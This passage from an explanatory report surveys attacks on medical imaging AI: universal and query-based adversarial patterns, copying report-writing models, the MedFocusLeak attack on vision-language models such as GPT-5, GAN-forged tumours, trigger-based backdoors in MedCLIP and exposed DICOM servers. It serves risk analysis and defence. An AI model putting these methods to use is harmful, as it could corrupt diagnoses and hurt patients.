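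*Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) then replaced the medical images with 100,000 photographs from ImageNet. Fine-tuning doesn't change a pre-trained network much, so the researchers expected a medical classifier to react to photographs much as it reacts to scans. They also tried 100,000 photographs from Open Images to check whether the attack worked only with the photographs used for pre-training. They attacked the Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG16 models from the earlier study.

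The photographs worked as a substitute for medical images, but less well. At the 4% limit, patterns made from the photographs changed about 80% of Inception-v3's labels on skin images and 50% on X-rays. On OCT scans, at a limit of 8%, they changed about 60% of labels with ImageNet and 40% with Open Images. The OCT results were worse than those of the medical patterns, even though the photograph patterns were larger.

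The 50% figure for X-rays understates the harm. Half of the test X-rays showed pneumonia, and under attack the model classified most images as normal. It therefore missed most of the pneumonia cases, while still classifying most healthy patients correctly.

Minagi and colleagues also made patterns designed to make the model put every image in one chosen class. The next table compares patterns made from medical images with patterns made from ImageNet photographs. Each cell gives the percentage of test images that the model put in the chosen class, with the figure for medical images first.

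| Chosen class | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: ordinary mole | 97.9 / 98.8 | 99.2 / 96.2 | 98.7 / 86.6 | 64–73 |
| Skin: melanoma | 97.1 / 97.1 | 97.7 / 96.0 | 97.6 / 10.5 | 9–15 |
| OCT: normal retina | 98.2 / 98.2 | 99.4 / 99.7 | 98.6 / 92.3 | 27–29 |
| OCT: abnormal new blood vessels | 99.3 / 99.2 | 99.7 / 35.5 | 99.9 / 98.3 | 25–27 |
| X-ray: no pneumonia | 99.3 / 97.6 | 99.3 / 100 | 99.6 / 95.7 | 54–56 |
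| X-ray: pneumonia | 97.8 / 60.0 | 99.1 / 75.3 | 99.8 / 72.3 | 44–46 |

In 12 of the 18 comparisons, the photographs came within 7 percentage points of the medical images. They worked well for hiding disease, as every architecture classified at least 92% of images as "normal retina" or "no pneumonia".

Patterns made from photographs did worst at producing false pneumonia diagnoses. Minagi and colleagues point out that the X-ray models already labelled about 80% of the photographs as pneumonia, so the algorithm rarely updated the pattern. They suggest that an attacker could correct this by choosing a better mix of photographs.

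To test the role of pre-training, they trained Inception-v3 from random weights and attacked it with patterns twice as large. Patterns made from photographs changed 50.0% of labels on skin images, compared with 92.7% for patterns made from medical images. On X-rays, the figures were 22.2% and 45.9%. A developer could therefore weaken the attack by skipping pre-training, but accuracy on unaltered skin images fell from 87.7% to 79.2% without it, while accuracy on the other two tasks hardly changed.

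On OCT scans, though, photographs worked as well as medical images even without pre-training (75.3% and 74.5%), so shared ImageNet features cannot explain the result. Perhaps an attacker who has the weights can find a network's weak directions with almost any varied set of images.

All of these attacks used the target's weights, so the study shows that keeping the training images secret does little to protect a model whose weights are public. It does not show whether photographs are enough to attack a closed model. Minagi and colleagues argue that medical models are often open, citing COVID-Net, a published network for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They also suggest that attackers might estimate a closed model's weights from the standard network it started from. They did not test this, and the weak transfer between architectures gives reason to doubt that a rough estimate would be enough.

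### Using the target's answers instead of its gradient

If the target returns a confidence score for each diagnosis, an attacker without its weights can brighten one pixel slightly, submit the image, darken the same pixel, submit it again, and compare the results:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here eᵢ is a change to pixel i alone, h is the small size of that change, and L is the loss, which the attacker calculates from the returned scores. The result estimates one entry of the gradient. A grey image of 299 × 299 pixels has 89,401 entries, so estimating the full gradient would take 178,802 queries, and projected gradient descent needs a new gradient at every step. Practical query attacks use fewer queries by testing broad patterns instead of single pixels, and some simply keep any change that helps the attack.

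Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, built universal patterns by trial and error in this way. Their method picks a smooth wave pattern at random, adds it to or subtracts it from the current pattern δ, and scales the result back to the size limit. This gives a candidate δ′, which they add to every image in their set X and submit to the target. They keep the candidate if it lowers the target's total confidence in its original answers:

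$$\sum_{x \in X} p\big(C(x) \mid x+\delta'\big) < \sum_{x \in X} p\big(C(x) \mid x+\delta\big)$$

The left side is the summed confidence with the new pattern, and the right side is the same sum with the old pattern. If neither adding nor subtracting the wave helped, they discarded it and picked another. They allowed up to 5,000 rounds.

Koga and Takemoto used the same three tasks and three architectures as Minagi and colleagues. Depending on the architecture, their patterns changed 72% to 79% of labels on skin images, 45% to 75% on OCT scans and 42% to 52% on X-rays. These rates are close to those of the patterns made from photographs, but Koga and Takemoto did not use the models' weights.

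The attack was better at creating false alarms than at hiding disease. It caused models to classify 92% to 98% of X-rays as pneumonia, and a similar share of OCT scans as showing abnormal new blood vessels. On OCT scans, attempts to produce a normal result did no better than random patterns against any architecture. On X-rays, attempts to produce a "no pneumonia" result worked well only against VGG16, with a 97.4% success rate. An insurer's opponent who wants a false diagnosis would therefore usually have much better prospects with this method than someone who wants a real diagnosis missed.

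Each round of the attack tests one or two candidates on every image in the set, so 5,000 rounds take up to 2 million queries with Koga and Takemoto's 200 X-rays and up to 10 million with their 1,000 skin images. At ten images a second, 10 million queries would take about twelve days. Koga and Takemoto argue that the number matters little, since the attacker runs the queries only once and can then reuse the pattern on any patient. Their argument holds only if the target accepts that many images and returns confidence scores for every class, as their method requires.

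Koga and Takemoto's attacker also had medical images. They avoided the target's training images but built each pattern from 200 to 1,000 test images from the same collection. The attack still worked with 100 skin images, changing more than half the labels for Inception-v3 and VGG16 and about 30% for ResNet-50. Closing a public archive of 100,000 images would not stop an attacker who needs only 100 and can find them elsewhere. Minagi and colleagues think ordinary photographs could replace even these medical images, but they did not test this in a query attack.

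The approach also extends to vision-language models, which reply in text to an image and a written question. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* reports that such attacks are feasible on medical models when the attacker can see the scores for each possible next piece of text. Many chat services return only the finished text, which gives an attacker much less information per query.

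### Copying a model from its answers

An attacker can also use the target model's answers as training labels. The attacker submits many images, records the answers, and trains a surrogate model to reproduce them. Because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, all further design work can happen without querying the target.

Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, copied models that write radiology reports. They submitted everyday photographs instead of X-rays and collected the target model's reports. Photographs yield rather uniform reports, so a second language model rewrote them to add variety. The researchers also added adversarial perturbations to the photographs to bring them closer to the input the target was built for, then trained their own model on the resulting pairs of photographs and reports.

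They tested the copies on two sets of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and IU X-Ray. In one experiment, they built a copy of Med-Flamingo, an open medical model, from IDEFICS, a general one. The copy did better than one made with an older method, and it beat Med-Flamingo itself on two measures of text similarity. Those measures compare a report with a radiologist's by wording or general meaning, so a report can score well and still put a finding in the wrong lung.

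A good copy may also not be a good surrogate. Shen and colleagues wanted to show that copying threatens a company's intellectual property, and similar reports are enough for that. Misleading the original model requires its decision boundaries to lie close to the copy's, which text similarity does not measure. The study makes it plausible that an attacker could obtain a medical surrogate without medical training images by making many queries, but the text scores do not show how well attacks would transfer from it.

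### Attacks designed on general-purpose models

*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, April 2026) presents MedFocusLeak, an attack that needs neither the target model's weights nor queries to it. The attack uses four public versions of CLIP, a type of network that learns to match images with their captions, as surrogates for the target. Three come from OpenAI and one from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models. None is a medical model. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and images with similar content get similar embeddings.

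The attack starts with the correct findings for a scan. A language model changes a few words, such as "left" to "right" or "mild" to "moderate", so that the text becomes wrong but stays plausible. The method then writes the false findings on a blank white image and optimises text and image together to produce a target image. An open model called MedSAM outlines the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis, and the attack picks the ten largest square patches in the background. It changes only those patches, so that their embeddings approach the target's:

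$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[-\cos\big(E(\tau(x + M \odot \delta)),\, E(\tau(x_{\text{target}}))\big)\Big], \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

E is the surrogates' embedding, and τ is a random crop, used so that the pattern doesn't depend on one exact position. M is a mask that equals 1 inside the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying by it leaves the anatomy unchanged. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so minimising its negative aligns them. A second term in the loss shifts the model's attention from the anatomy to the altered background.

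Ghosh and colleagues tried this on 1,000 images from MIMIC-CXR and two other public collections, SkinCAP and MedTrinity. They attacked six vision-language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives their attack's average score for misleading each model, from 0 to 1, next to the score of the best of five earlier attacks. For the last three models, the figures are averages of the published scores for six types of image.

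| Target | Type | MedFocusLeak | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B | Open, general | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Open, general | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | Open, medical | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | Closed, general | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed, general | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Open, medical | 0.40 | 0.33 |

A language model, which the researchers call GPT 4.0, assigned these scores by comparing each target's text for the unaltered image with its text for the altered one. The researchers told it to give 0.7 or more for a clear change to a diagnostic detail, 0.4 to 0.6 for a partial or ambiguous one, and close to 0 if the text switched to another type of scan. Because the scores are not success rates, the averages for GPT-5 and Gemini, which fall in the 0.4 to 0.6 range, could come from many ambiguous changes or from a mixture of complete successes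 and complete failures. These two possibilities would have very different consequences for patients.

The judge compared two outputs of the same model, so it measured whether the text changed, not whether the first output was correct. The comparison with earlier attacks also leaves out random noise of the same strength, which would show how much the wording changes without a deliberately designed attack.

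In their main table, Ghosh and colleagues report that their attack, MedFocusLeak, scores about 0.41 on GPT-5 in a combined measure of misleading the model and keeping the image similar. That is about a quarter higher than the 0.33 for an earlier attack, AttackVLM. These scores do not support their claim that MedFocusLeak nearly doubles the strongest earlier result.

Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, also rated 30 images of each type on five-point scales. They gave the altered text 3.94 for its potential to mislead, where 5 means a likely serious diagnostic error. This rating is better evidence of clinical harm than the automatic score. They rated image quality only 3.5, where 3 means noticeable changes and 5 means indistinguishable from the original. The researchers call the changes imperceptible, but the raters evidently noticed some of them.

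This is unsurprising given MedFocusLeak's larger budget. Its 16/255 is about 6.3% of the full intensity range, compared with 1% for Bortsova and colleagues (0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1), so it could change a pixel about six times as much, although only in the background. When its budget was cut to 4/255, or 1.6% of the range, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.43 for Qwen and from 0.48 to 0.33 for Gemini.

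### How far MedFocusLeak depends on medical data

The 1,000 medical images were used to test the attack, not to train the surrogates. A real attacker would need only the scan they wanted to alter, so in that sense the attack does not require a medical dataset.

MedSAM is the exception, because a model that outlines organs and lesions has to be trained on medical images. The attacker downloads its weights and never sees those images, so withdrawing the datasets now would not take away the tool. MedSAM is used only to set where the pattern may go and where the attention should move away from, while the CLIP networks determine the pattern itself. Ghosh and colleagues describe the need for a good segmentation model as a bottleneck, but someone with a single scan to alter could probably outline the lesion by hand.

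The surrogate models mattered more. When the researchers left out LAION's CLIP model, the largest of the four, the score fell to 0.04 for Gemini and 0.03 for MedVLM-R1. That general-purpose model accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect on those two targets. It is free to download and has no connection to any hospital, so a policy that restricted medical images would not limit access to it.

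A related attack targets systems that look up similar cases before writing a report. In *Medusa*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) alter an X-ray so that its embedding moves towards text describing a false diagnosis. The system then retrieves the wrong reference reports and bases its answer on them. They report an average success rate above 90% for pneumonia reports and the diagnosis of oedema (fluid in the lungs) with well-chosen settings ("under appropriate parameter configuration"). They also assume that the attacker knows roughly how the system works and may know that it searches with a medical version of CLIP. Open medical weights would help such an attacker even if no images were public.

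### Comparing the attackers

None of these experiments tested an attacker who had neither medical images nor model weights and whose target was a closed diagnostic classifier. Minagi and colleagues had the weights, Koga and Takemoto had medical images, and Ghosh and colleagues attacked models that write text. Withholding datasets may still be a real obstacle for such an attacker, but it is a small one if the target's weights are public or the target is a general vision-language model whose features resemble CLIP's.

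An attacker also needs skill, though public code reduces how much. Hirano, Minagi, Koga and their co-authors all used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library of attacks, and published their own code. Coding assistants may further reduce the skill needed. Ghosh and colleagues used language models to help with coding and implementation, but they are specialists and did not measure how much time or expertise this saved. Their experience does not show that a novice could build the same attack.

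The table compares four attackers who lack the target's weights.

| What the attacker has | Other ingredients | Main costs | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's training data | The target's architecture | Obtaining the data, which takes a leak if they are private; training a surrogate | Retinal AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 (Bortsova and colleagues) |
| Similar public data | The target's architecture | Collecting tens of thousands of labelled images; training a surrogate | Retinal AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.56 (Bortsova and colleagues) |
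| Only general open models | The scan to alter; MedSAM or a hand-drawn outline; a language model to write false findings | 300 optimisation steps per image on powerful graphics processors; more visible changes | Average judge's score of 0.40 to 0.79 (Ghosh and colleagues) |
| Only queries | 200 to 1,000 medical images; confidence scores for every class | Up to 2 to 10 million queries for each pattern | 42% to 79% of labels changed (Koga and Takemoto) |

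The results in the last column cannot be used to rank the attackers, because an AUC, a share of changed labels and a judge's score for changes in wording measure different things. Both retinal results also come from the weaker form of the attack, in which the networks had no ImageNet pre-training.

The attackers also worked under different limits. Bortsova and colleagues designed a separate pattern for each image and changed no pixel by more than 1% of the range. Koga and Takemoto had to find one pattern for all images, which is harder, but their limit on OCT scans allowed changes of about 8%. To measure how much protection secrecy gives, an experiment would have to test all four attackers against the same privately trained classifier, with the same limits and the same measure of success.

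## Can open data be used to forge scans or corrupt training?

Open data can help someone forge a scan, for example by adding a tumour, which can mislead doctors as well as models. The forger has to learn what disease looks like or use a tool already trained on medical images, so access to such images helps. Data poisoning means altering the images or labels that a developer will later use for training. Permission to download a collection does not let someone change the data that other people will use.

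### Adding and removing tumours in CT scans

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues describe building software that adds signs of lung cancer to CT scans or removes them. It uses generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against each other improves both.

The researchers cut small cubes out of real scans, blanked the centre of each cube and trained two generators to fill the gap. They trained one only on cubes containing large nodules (round growths that may be cancer), so it fills any gap with a nodule. They trained the other only on cubes containing tiny benign nodules, so it fills the gap with tissue that looks healthy. To alter a patient's scan, the software cuts out a cube at the chosen place, blanks and fills its centre, adds noise to match the rest of the scan, and pastes the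 cube back.

Mirsky and colleagues took all their training images from LIDC-IDRI, a free collection of lung scans. They used 888 scans, in which radiologists had marked the position and diameter of 1,186 nodules. Only 169 of these nodules were the right size for training the generator that adds cancer, and the researchers expanded them to 11,323 examples by flipping, shifting and rotating them. Training each pair of networks took 26 hours on one graphics card.

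In the first trial, three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. They reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings of patients with added nodules and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of patients with removed nodules. A prize-winning cancer detection model reported cancer in all 30 patients with added nodules and missed it in 26 of the 30 with removed nodules. Mirsky and colleagues write that the model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was altered, but their table contradicts this.

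They then warned the radiologists and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancer and 87% of those with removed cancer. There were three radiologists and five patients of each kind, so each percentage is based on only 15 readings.

Open data made this forgery convenient, but 169 nodules is a small number. A large hospital probably has more in its own archive, and an intruder has to get into such a system anyway to replace a patient's scan. It would be harder to find a substitute for the radiologists' markings, although nodule-detection software could do some of the marking. The test scans also came from LIDC-IDRI, so the trials are weaker evidence for how the forgery would work on scans from other hospitals' machines.

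### Altered mammograms from a hospital archive

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues made similar forgeries with a hospital's own images. They used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women screened at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center between 2007 and 2014. They trained a classifier to detect breast cancer and two generators, one to insert cancerous tissue and the other to remove it.

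Zhou and colleagues counted only the test images that the classifier had classified correctly before they were altered. Removing cancer changed the result for 42 of 44 images, and inserting cancer changed it for 209 of 319, for a combined 251 of 363 (69.1%). Removal may have succeeded more often partly because the classifier already tended to classify images as negative. It had missed 30 of the 74 real cancers before any alteration.

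When Zhou and colleagues gave each forgery the label that matched its new appearance, the classifier's AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.82 on the real images, so in one sense it was classifying the forgeries correctly. Adversarial training would therefore be a poor defence. It teaches a model to ignore faint patterns, but a model that responds correctly to visible tumours will also respond to convincing fake ones.

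Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether images were real or forged. After a first round, they studied 100 real images, each next to its forged version and a picture of the difference between the two, and tried again with new images. The table shows the percentage of each kind that they identified correctly before and after this training.

| Reader's experience | Real images, before → after | Forged images, before → after |
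|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 94% → 85% | 29% → 30% |
| 13 years | 65% → 49% | 51% → 65% |
| 12 years | 100% → 97% | 35% → 51% |
| 7 years | 94% → 95% | 71% → 70% |
| Under 1 year | 61% → 65% | 44% → 27% |

The training helped two readers spot forgeries, though one of them also became much more suspicious of real images. The least experienced reader got worse at spotting forgeries. The conditions were also easier than in a clinic, since the readers' only job was to look for fakes.

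In Zhou and colleagues' study, the attacker had images from the same hospital as the target. They suggest that an attacker could instead train the generators on outside images, since mammography is so common, but they did not test this. Their results show what an insider could do with private data, but not how well a public collection would work in its place.

### X-rays invented by ChatGPT and RoentGen

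A forger can now also ask a general AI product for an X-ray. In March 2026, Tordjman and colleagues published a study of such images in the journal *Radiology*. According to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, 17 radiologists from six countries examined 264 X-rays, half of them fake. ChatGPT, using OpenAI's GPT-4o model, produced fakes of several parts of the body, and RoentGen, a generator developed at Stanford, produced fake chest X-rays.

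The radiologists first rated the quality of the ChatGPT set and gave diagnoses, without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 7 of the 17 radiologists (41%) said that some of the images were AI-generated, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. The researchers then told them about the fakes and asked them to sort the images into real and synthetic.

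| | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | RoentGen |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the body | Several | Chest |
| Synthetic and real images | 77 of each | 55 of each |
| Mean accuracy of warned radiologists | 75% (95% confidence interval 68–81%) | 70% (62–78%) |
| Accuracy of four AI models | 56–85% | 52–89% |

The warned radiologists did better than the 50% expected from guessing but still made many errors. Their individual scores on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%, and experience made no measurable difference. The fakes often had overly smooth bones, unusually symmetrical lungs and overly clean fracture lines.

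Radiologists found RoentGen's images slightly harder to identify as synthetic than ChatGPT's, but the difference could be due to chance (P = .07). The comparison is also uneven, because the ChatGPT images covered many body parts and the radiologists saw them first, which gave them some practice before the RoentGen set.

The generators differ more clearly in how they were built. In *RoentGen*, Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022) started with Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates images from text, and trained it further on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, each paired with a radiologist's written impression. They used two training sets, one with 38,009 images taken from a single angle and another with 175,622 taken from several. The longest training run they list took a day on a cluster of powerful graphics processors.

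RoentGen therefore depended on shared medical data, but access to that data required credentials. RSNA describes the generator as open-source, and someone with a copy can make new chest X-rays without applying for access to the originals. As with MedSAM, restrictions on the data are less effective once the trained model is available.

In 2022, Chambon and colleagues found that adapting Stable Diffusion with only a few X-rays brought its output much closer to real images. On a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better, the unmodified model scored 275.0 and the adapted version scored 122.4. The adapted version could produce convincing chest X-rays with simple signs of disease, although they were not very varied. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* describes a later generator, ChexGen, that also starts from part of Stable Diffusion.

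The *Radiology* study shows that a person can make a plausible fake X-ray with ChatGPT without obtaining a dataset or training a model. It cannot show whether OpenAI needed open medical data to build GPT-4o, which may have learned from X-rays published on the web.

These results apply to whole X-rays that belong to no real patient. Zhou and colleagues note that radiologists can often recognise a swapped image by comparing it with the patient's earlier scans and notes. This check is weaker in the case that worries Tordjman, a lawsuit over an invented fracture, because there may be no earlier X-ray of the same bone. The study did not test whether a general product can alter a real patient's CT scan so that it still matches the patient's anatomy, which is a different task. Tordjman expects AI-generated CT and MRI scans to come next.

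### How a few altered images plant a backdoor

A poisoner can plant a backdoor in a classifier by changing a small part of its training data. Suppose the aim is for the model to call certain diseased X-rays normal. The poisoner takes some X-rays that show disease, adds a trigger such as a small white square near the edge, and changes their labels to "normal". The developer, unaware of this, trains on the whole collection and so minimises

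$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \sum_{x\in P} L(\theta, x+t, y_{\text{target}})$$

D is the set of untouched images with their correct labels, and P is the small set of poisoned images. The trigger is t, and y_target is the label the poisoner wants, here "normal". As before, L is the loss and θ is the model's weights.

The network can fit both the clean and the poisoned images. From images without the square, it learns the usual signs of disease. The poisoned images show those signs but are labeled "normal", so the easiest way to lower the loss is to learn that the square means "normal". The model does well on ordinary test images because they don't contain the square, so the developer has no obvious reason to suspect it.

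To use the backdoor, the attacker has to add the square to a new patient's X-ray before the model analyzes it. The attacker therefore needs access to the clinic's images as well as the training data, unless the trigger is something that occurs naturally, such as a feature common in one group of patients.

### A backdoor in a medical image-text model

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, attacked MedCLIP, a model that learns to match chest X-rays with written findings. Many medical collections have diagnostic labels but no reports, so MedCLIP's training matches an image with any text that has similar labels. It scores the match between image i and text j as

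$$s_{ij} = \frac{I_i \cdot T_j}{\lVert I_i\rVert\,\lVert T_j\rVert}$$

where Iᵢ and Tⱼ are lists of the labels for the image and the text. The score is highest when the labels agree. This gets more use out of scarce data, but it also multiplies errors. If someone relabels a pneumonia X-ray as normal, the training matches it with every "normal" text in the same batch, instead of spoiling just one pair.

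In the first part of the attack, Jin and colleagues added a trigger to a small share of the images and gave them false labels. One trigger was a white square covering about 2% of the image, placed at the bottom centre to blend in with the outline of the chest. In the second part, they retrained MedCLIP with a custom two-term loss function that keeps the model's internal representations of clean images the same and pushes those of images with the trigger away from the original.

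The attack using both parts had a reported success rate of 99% with false labels on only 0.05% of the data, or 5 images in every 10,000. MedCLIP still worked normally on clean images, and the tested defences did not reliably detect the backdoor.

Jin and colleagues' 99% figure is evidence about the risk of using open weights from an unknown source, not about the risk of using public datasets. They describe an attacker who downloads a published model, tampers with it and uploads the altered version to a site such as Hugging Face. Someone who could only slip bad images into a public collection could not carry out the second part of the attack, because it requires control of the training process. Jin and colleagues also consider it difficult to poison the original training of a large company's model, given the amount of data and the company's controls.

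They also observe that many medical images naturally contain small patches that resemble triggers, and that medical labels are often wrong. A network could learn a false association from these without an attacker. The natural patches may also limit a crude attack, since correctly labelled images that contain them would teach the network to ignore such patches.

### How many poisoned images are enough?

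In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues review 41 security studies and conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are typically enough to plant a backdoor. They argue that very large datasets offer little protection and that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the whole.

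They reason that a network learns a trigger from repeated exposure. A developer who goes through the training data three to five times shows the network 250 poisoned images 750 to 1,250 times in total, however many clean images there are. If clean images never contain the trigger, they don't train the network to unlearn it. In a collection of a million images, those 250 would be 0.025%, too few to stand out in ordinary quality checks.

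In laboratory experiments on convolutional networks, 100 to 500 poisoned images in datasets of 10,000 to a million gave attack success rates of 70% to 95%. Most of these experiments used standard collections of everyday pictures, with only some medical images. The experiments on vision transformers used general image benchmarks, and 200 to 400 poisoned images gave success rates of 65% to 85%. Medical classifiers could plausibly behave the same way, but the review gives much less direct evidence for them.

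Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that their claims about hospitals are projections. None of the eight scenarios they describe is a documented incident. In one, a hospital insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to the data for a pneumonia detector, which then misses the disease in a particular group of patients. Using expert judgement rather than measurements, they estimate that the hospital would take 6 to 12 months to notice, partly because the errors would resemble known inequalities in care. They rate another scenario, in which hundreds of recruits visit clinics with scripted symptoms, as low-confidence.

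Most of these scenarios involve people who already have access to a health system's internal data, such as radiology technicians and data analysts. None of the scenarios depends on a public image collection, so a hospital that shares no data would still face the same risk from insiders.

### Who can change a public collection?

Anyone can copy a free archive such as ChestX-ray14, but an outsider's changes affect only that copy. To alter the official version, an attacker would need access to the holder's account, an insider's help or a way to tamper with images at the hospitals that supply them. *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* says that changing existing medical training data may be difficult or even impossible, while adding new samples may be relatively easy. A collection with many suppliers, such as ReXGradient-160K, has more places where an attacker could add samples.

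A crowd-sourced collection accepts images from outside contributors, so an attacker who wants to corrupt training can submit some. If the curators accept a contributor's diagnosis without asking for a biopsy result or a second opinion, a false label may enter the collection.

A collection gathered from the web is the most exposed, because anyone who can publish a page may get material into it. Some large web collections also distribute lists of links instead of images, so the owner of a linked address can replace a picture after the compilers have checked it. The best medical evidence on data poisoning concerns text. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises an experiment by Alber and colleagues, who found that planting even a small amount of false medical information in a popular training set for language models produced harmful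 models. They simulated the attack, so their work does not show that anyone has done this in practice.

An attacker can bypass an archive's curators by downloading a trusted dataset, altering some labels and uploading the result under a familiar name. Developers who use compilations may not know which copy they have. Kirchhoff and colleagues found the same liver scans in several differently named datasets. An open licence does help the attacker here, because it allows anyone to redistribute the files.

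### Checking for tampering

Having many copies of a dataset also makes tampering easier to find. The dataset holder can publish a checksum for each file, a short code computed from the file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing even one pixel produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its code. A developer who downloads a copy from elsewhere can recompute the codes and compare them with the official list. That list has to come from a source the attacker does not control, because someone who can replace the images on a website may be able to replace the codes there too.

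If a dataset's holder keeps every old version, developers can compare releases and examine only the new images and labels. Developers who record which version they used can also work out which models need retraining if someone later finds a problem in the data.

Downloaded copies of a public archive add a safeguard against tampering that the archive's holder does not control. An attacker who secretly edits the official version cannot edit the copies that thousands of people already have, and anyone who compares the two will see the difference. Software that finds duplicate images could also help by flagging any scan that has different labels in two collections. Nobody outside a hospital can make these comparisons if its archive is closed. Abtahi and colleagues note that such archives often lack records of where their data came from, and that privacy law can restrict the checks across patients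 and institutions that might reveal an attack.

Comparing checksums does not reveal poisoning that happened before the first release, because every copy contains the same false labels. Finding them requires someone to examine the images, for example in an independent audit of the labels. A poisoned public release could also spread further than a poisoned private archive, since every developer who downloads it may train on it.

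A checksum can confirm that a published model's weights are the ones the uploader released, but not that the uploader is honest. A hospital can compare its copy's checksum with that of the original developer's release to rule out the kind of republished version that Jin and colleagues describe. If the original developer planted the backdoor, the hospital would have to test the model for an unknown trigger, which is much harder than comparing checksums.

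## Could these attacks be carried out against AI in clinical use?

Researchers in the laboratory give the altered image directly to the model, but in a hospital the image passes through several systems before any software analyses it. An attacker therefore has to control one of those systems or already be someone who supplies images.

### From scanner to report

A scanner or camera saves each image with the patient's details in DICOM format and sends it across the hospital's network to the PACS, which stores it. The AI software receives a copy and returns a result, such as a probability of disease or an outline around a suspicious area. A radiologist then looks at the image and the result on a workstation and writes the report. The table shows what an attacker would have to control at each stage.

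| Stage | What the attacker must control | Who might have that control |
|---|---|---|
| Before capture | Something in front of the lens or detector | Clinic staff |
| Scanner or camera | The device or its software | Clinic staff, service engineers |
| Hospital network | Images on their way between systems | Network staff, an intruder |
| PACS | Permission to add or replace images | PACS administrators, an intruder |
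| AI software | The images it receives, or its model file | The vendor, hospital IT staff |
| Workstation and report | A clinician's account | Clinicians, an intruder with a stolen password |

A faint adversarial pattern is worth using only if people will look at the image and someone will still act on the software's output. An attacker who can edit the final report has no need to mislead the AI. One who can replace images in the PACS could instead delete scans, demand a ransom or insert a forged tumour that fools the radiologist as well as the AI.

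An outsider has to get into the network, then find the right patient's image and alter it before the software analyses it. This is possible in principle. In their work on forged CT scans, Mirsky and colleagues tested a hospital's defences with its permission and intercepted scans on its internal network.

An insider can avoid the obstacles that outsiders face. A dermatologist who sends photographs to an insurer decides which files to send and can alter them first. Clinic staff may also have an account with the AI product, which lets them submit test images and see the results. Many outsiders lack this query access. However, some query attacks require millions of images, and an account that submitted that many would probably attract attention.

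### Exposed image servers

Some outsiders may not need to break in, because thousands of DICOM servers accept connections from anyone on the internet. Huq and Alves explain in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* that DICOM's designers assumed hospital networks would be isolated from the internet. The standard supports encryption and user logins but requires neither, and many products come with logins switched off. A server can check the name a connecting system gives, but the name is sent unencrypted and anyone can copy it.

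In 2020, the security company CybelAngel reported 45 million unprotected medical images on more than 2,000 servers. Huq and Alves, of the security vendor TrendAI, date that report to 2024. In November and December 2025, they found 3,627 exposed servers using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Only five used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM traffic.

The most careful recent count of DICOM servers reachable from the internet is by Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*. They scanned the internet in January 2026 and found 6,646 addresses that appeared to offer DICOM. They removed 2,625 that looked like decoys or faulty responses, such as machines that answered on an implausible number of ports. Of the 4,021 that remained, 42 refused the connection and 3,979 accepted it without a login or encryption.

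These totals were produced by different methods, so they do not show that exposure has nearly doubled since 2020. For the UK alone, Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* reports more than 30 systems on the standard DICOM port, while Huq and Alves list 75 servers across several ports. There is also no newer figure to compare with the 45 million images. Yaben and colleagues refused on ethical grounds to look at any records, and Huq and Alves did not connect to the servers.

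For the same reason, the count of 3,979 does not measure on how many servers a stranger could replace a scan. Yaben and colleagues only opened a connection and sent a harmless test message. They presume that a server that accepts both would accept other commands, but they did not check. They identified only 256 of the systems as known PACS products. Most ran open-source DICOM software, which printers, scanners and custom servers also use. It is unknown how many of the systems pass images to AI software.

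In the January scan, 1,551 of the servers ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. Owners were slow to secure their servers. After Yaben and colleagues warned them, fewer than 5% of the changes the team saw between April and May made a server safer, and some of those may have happened by chance.

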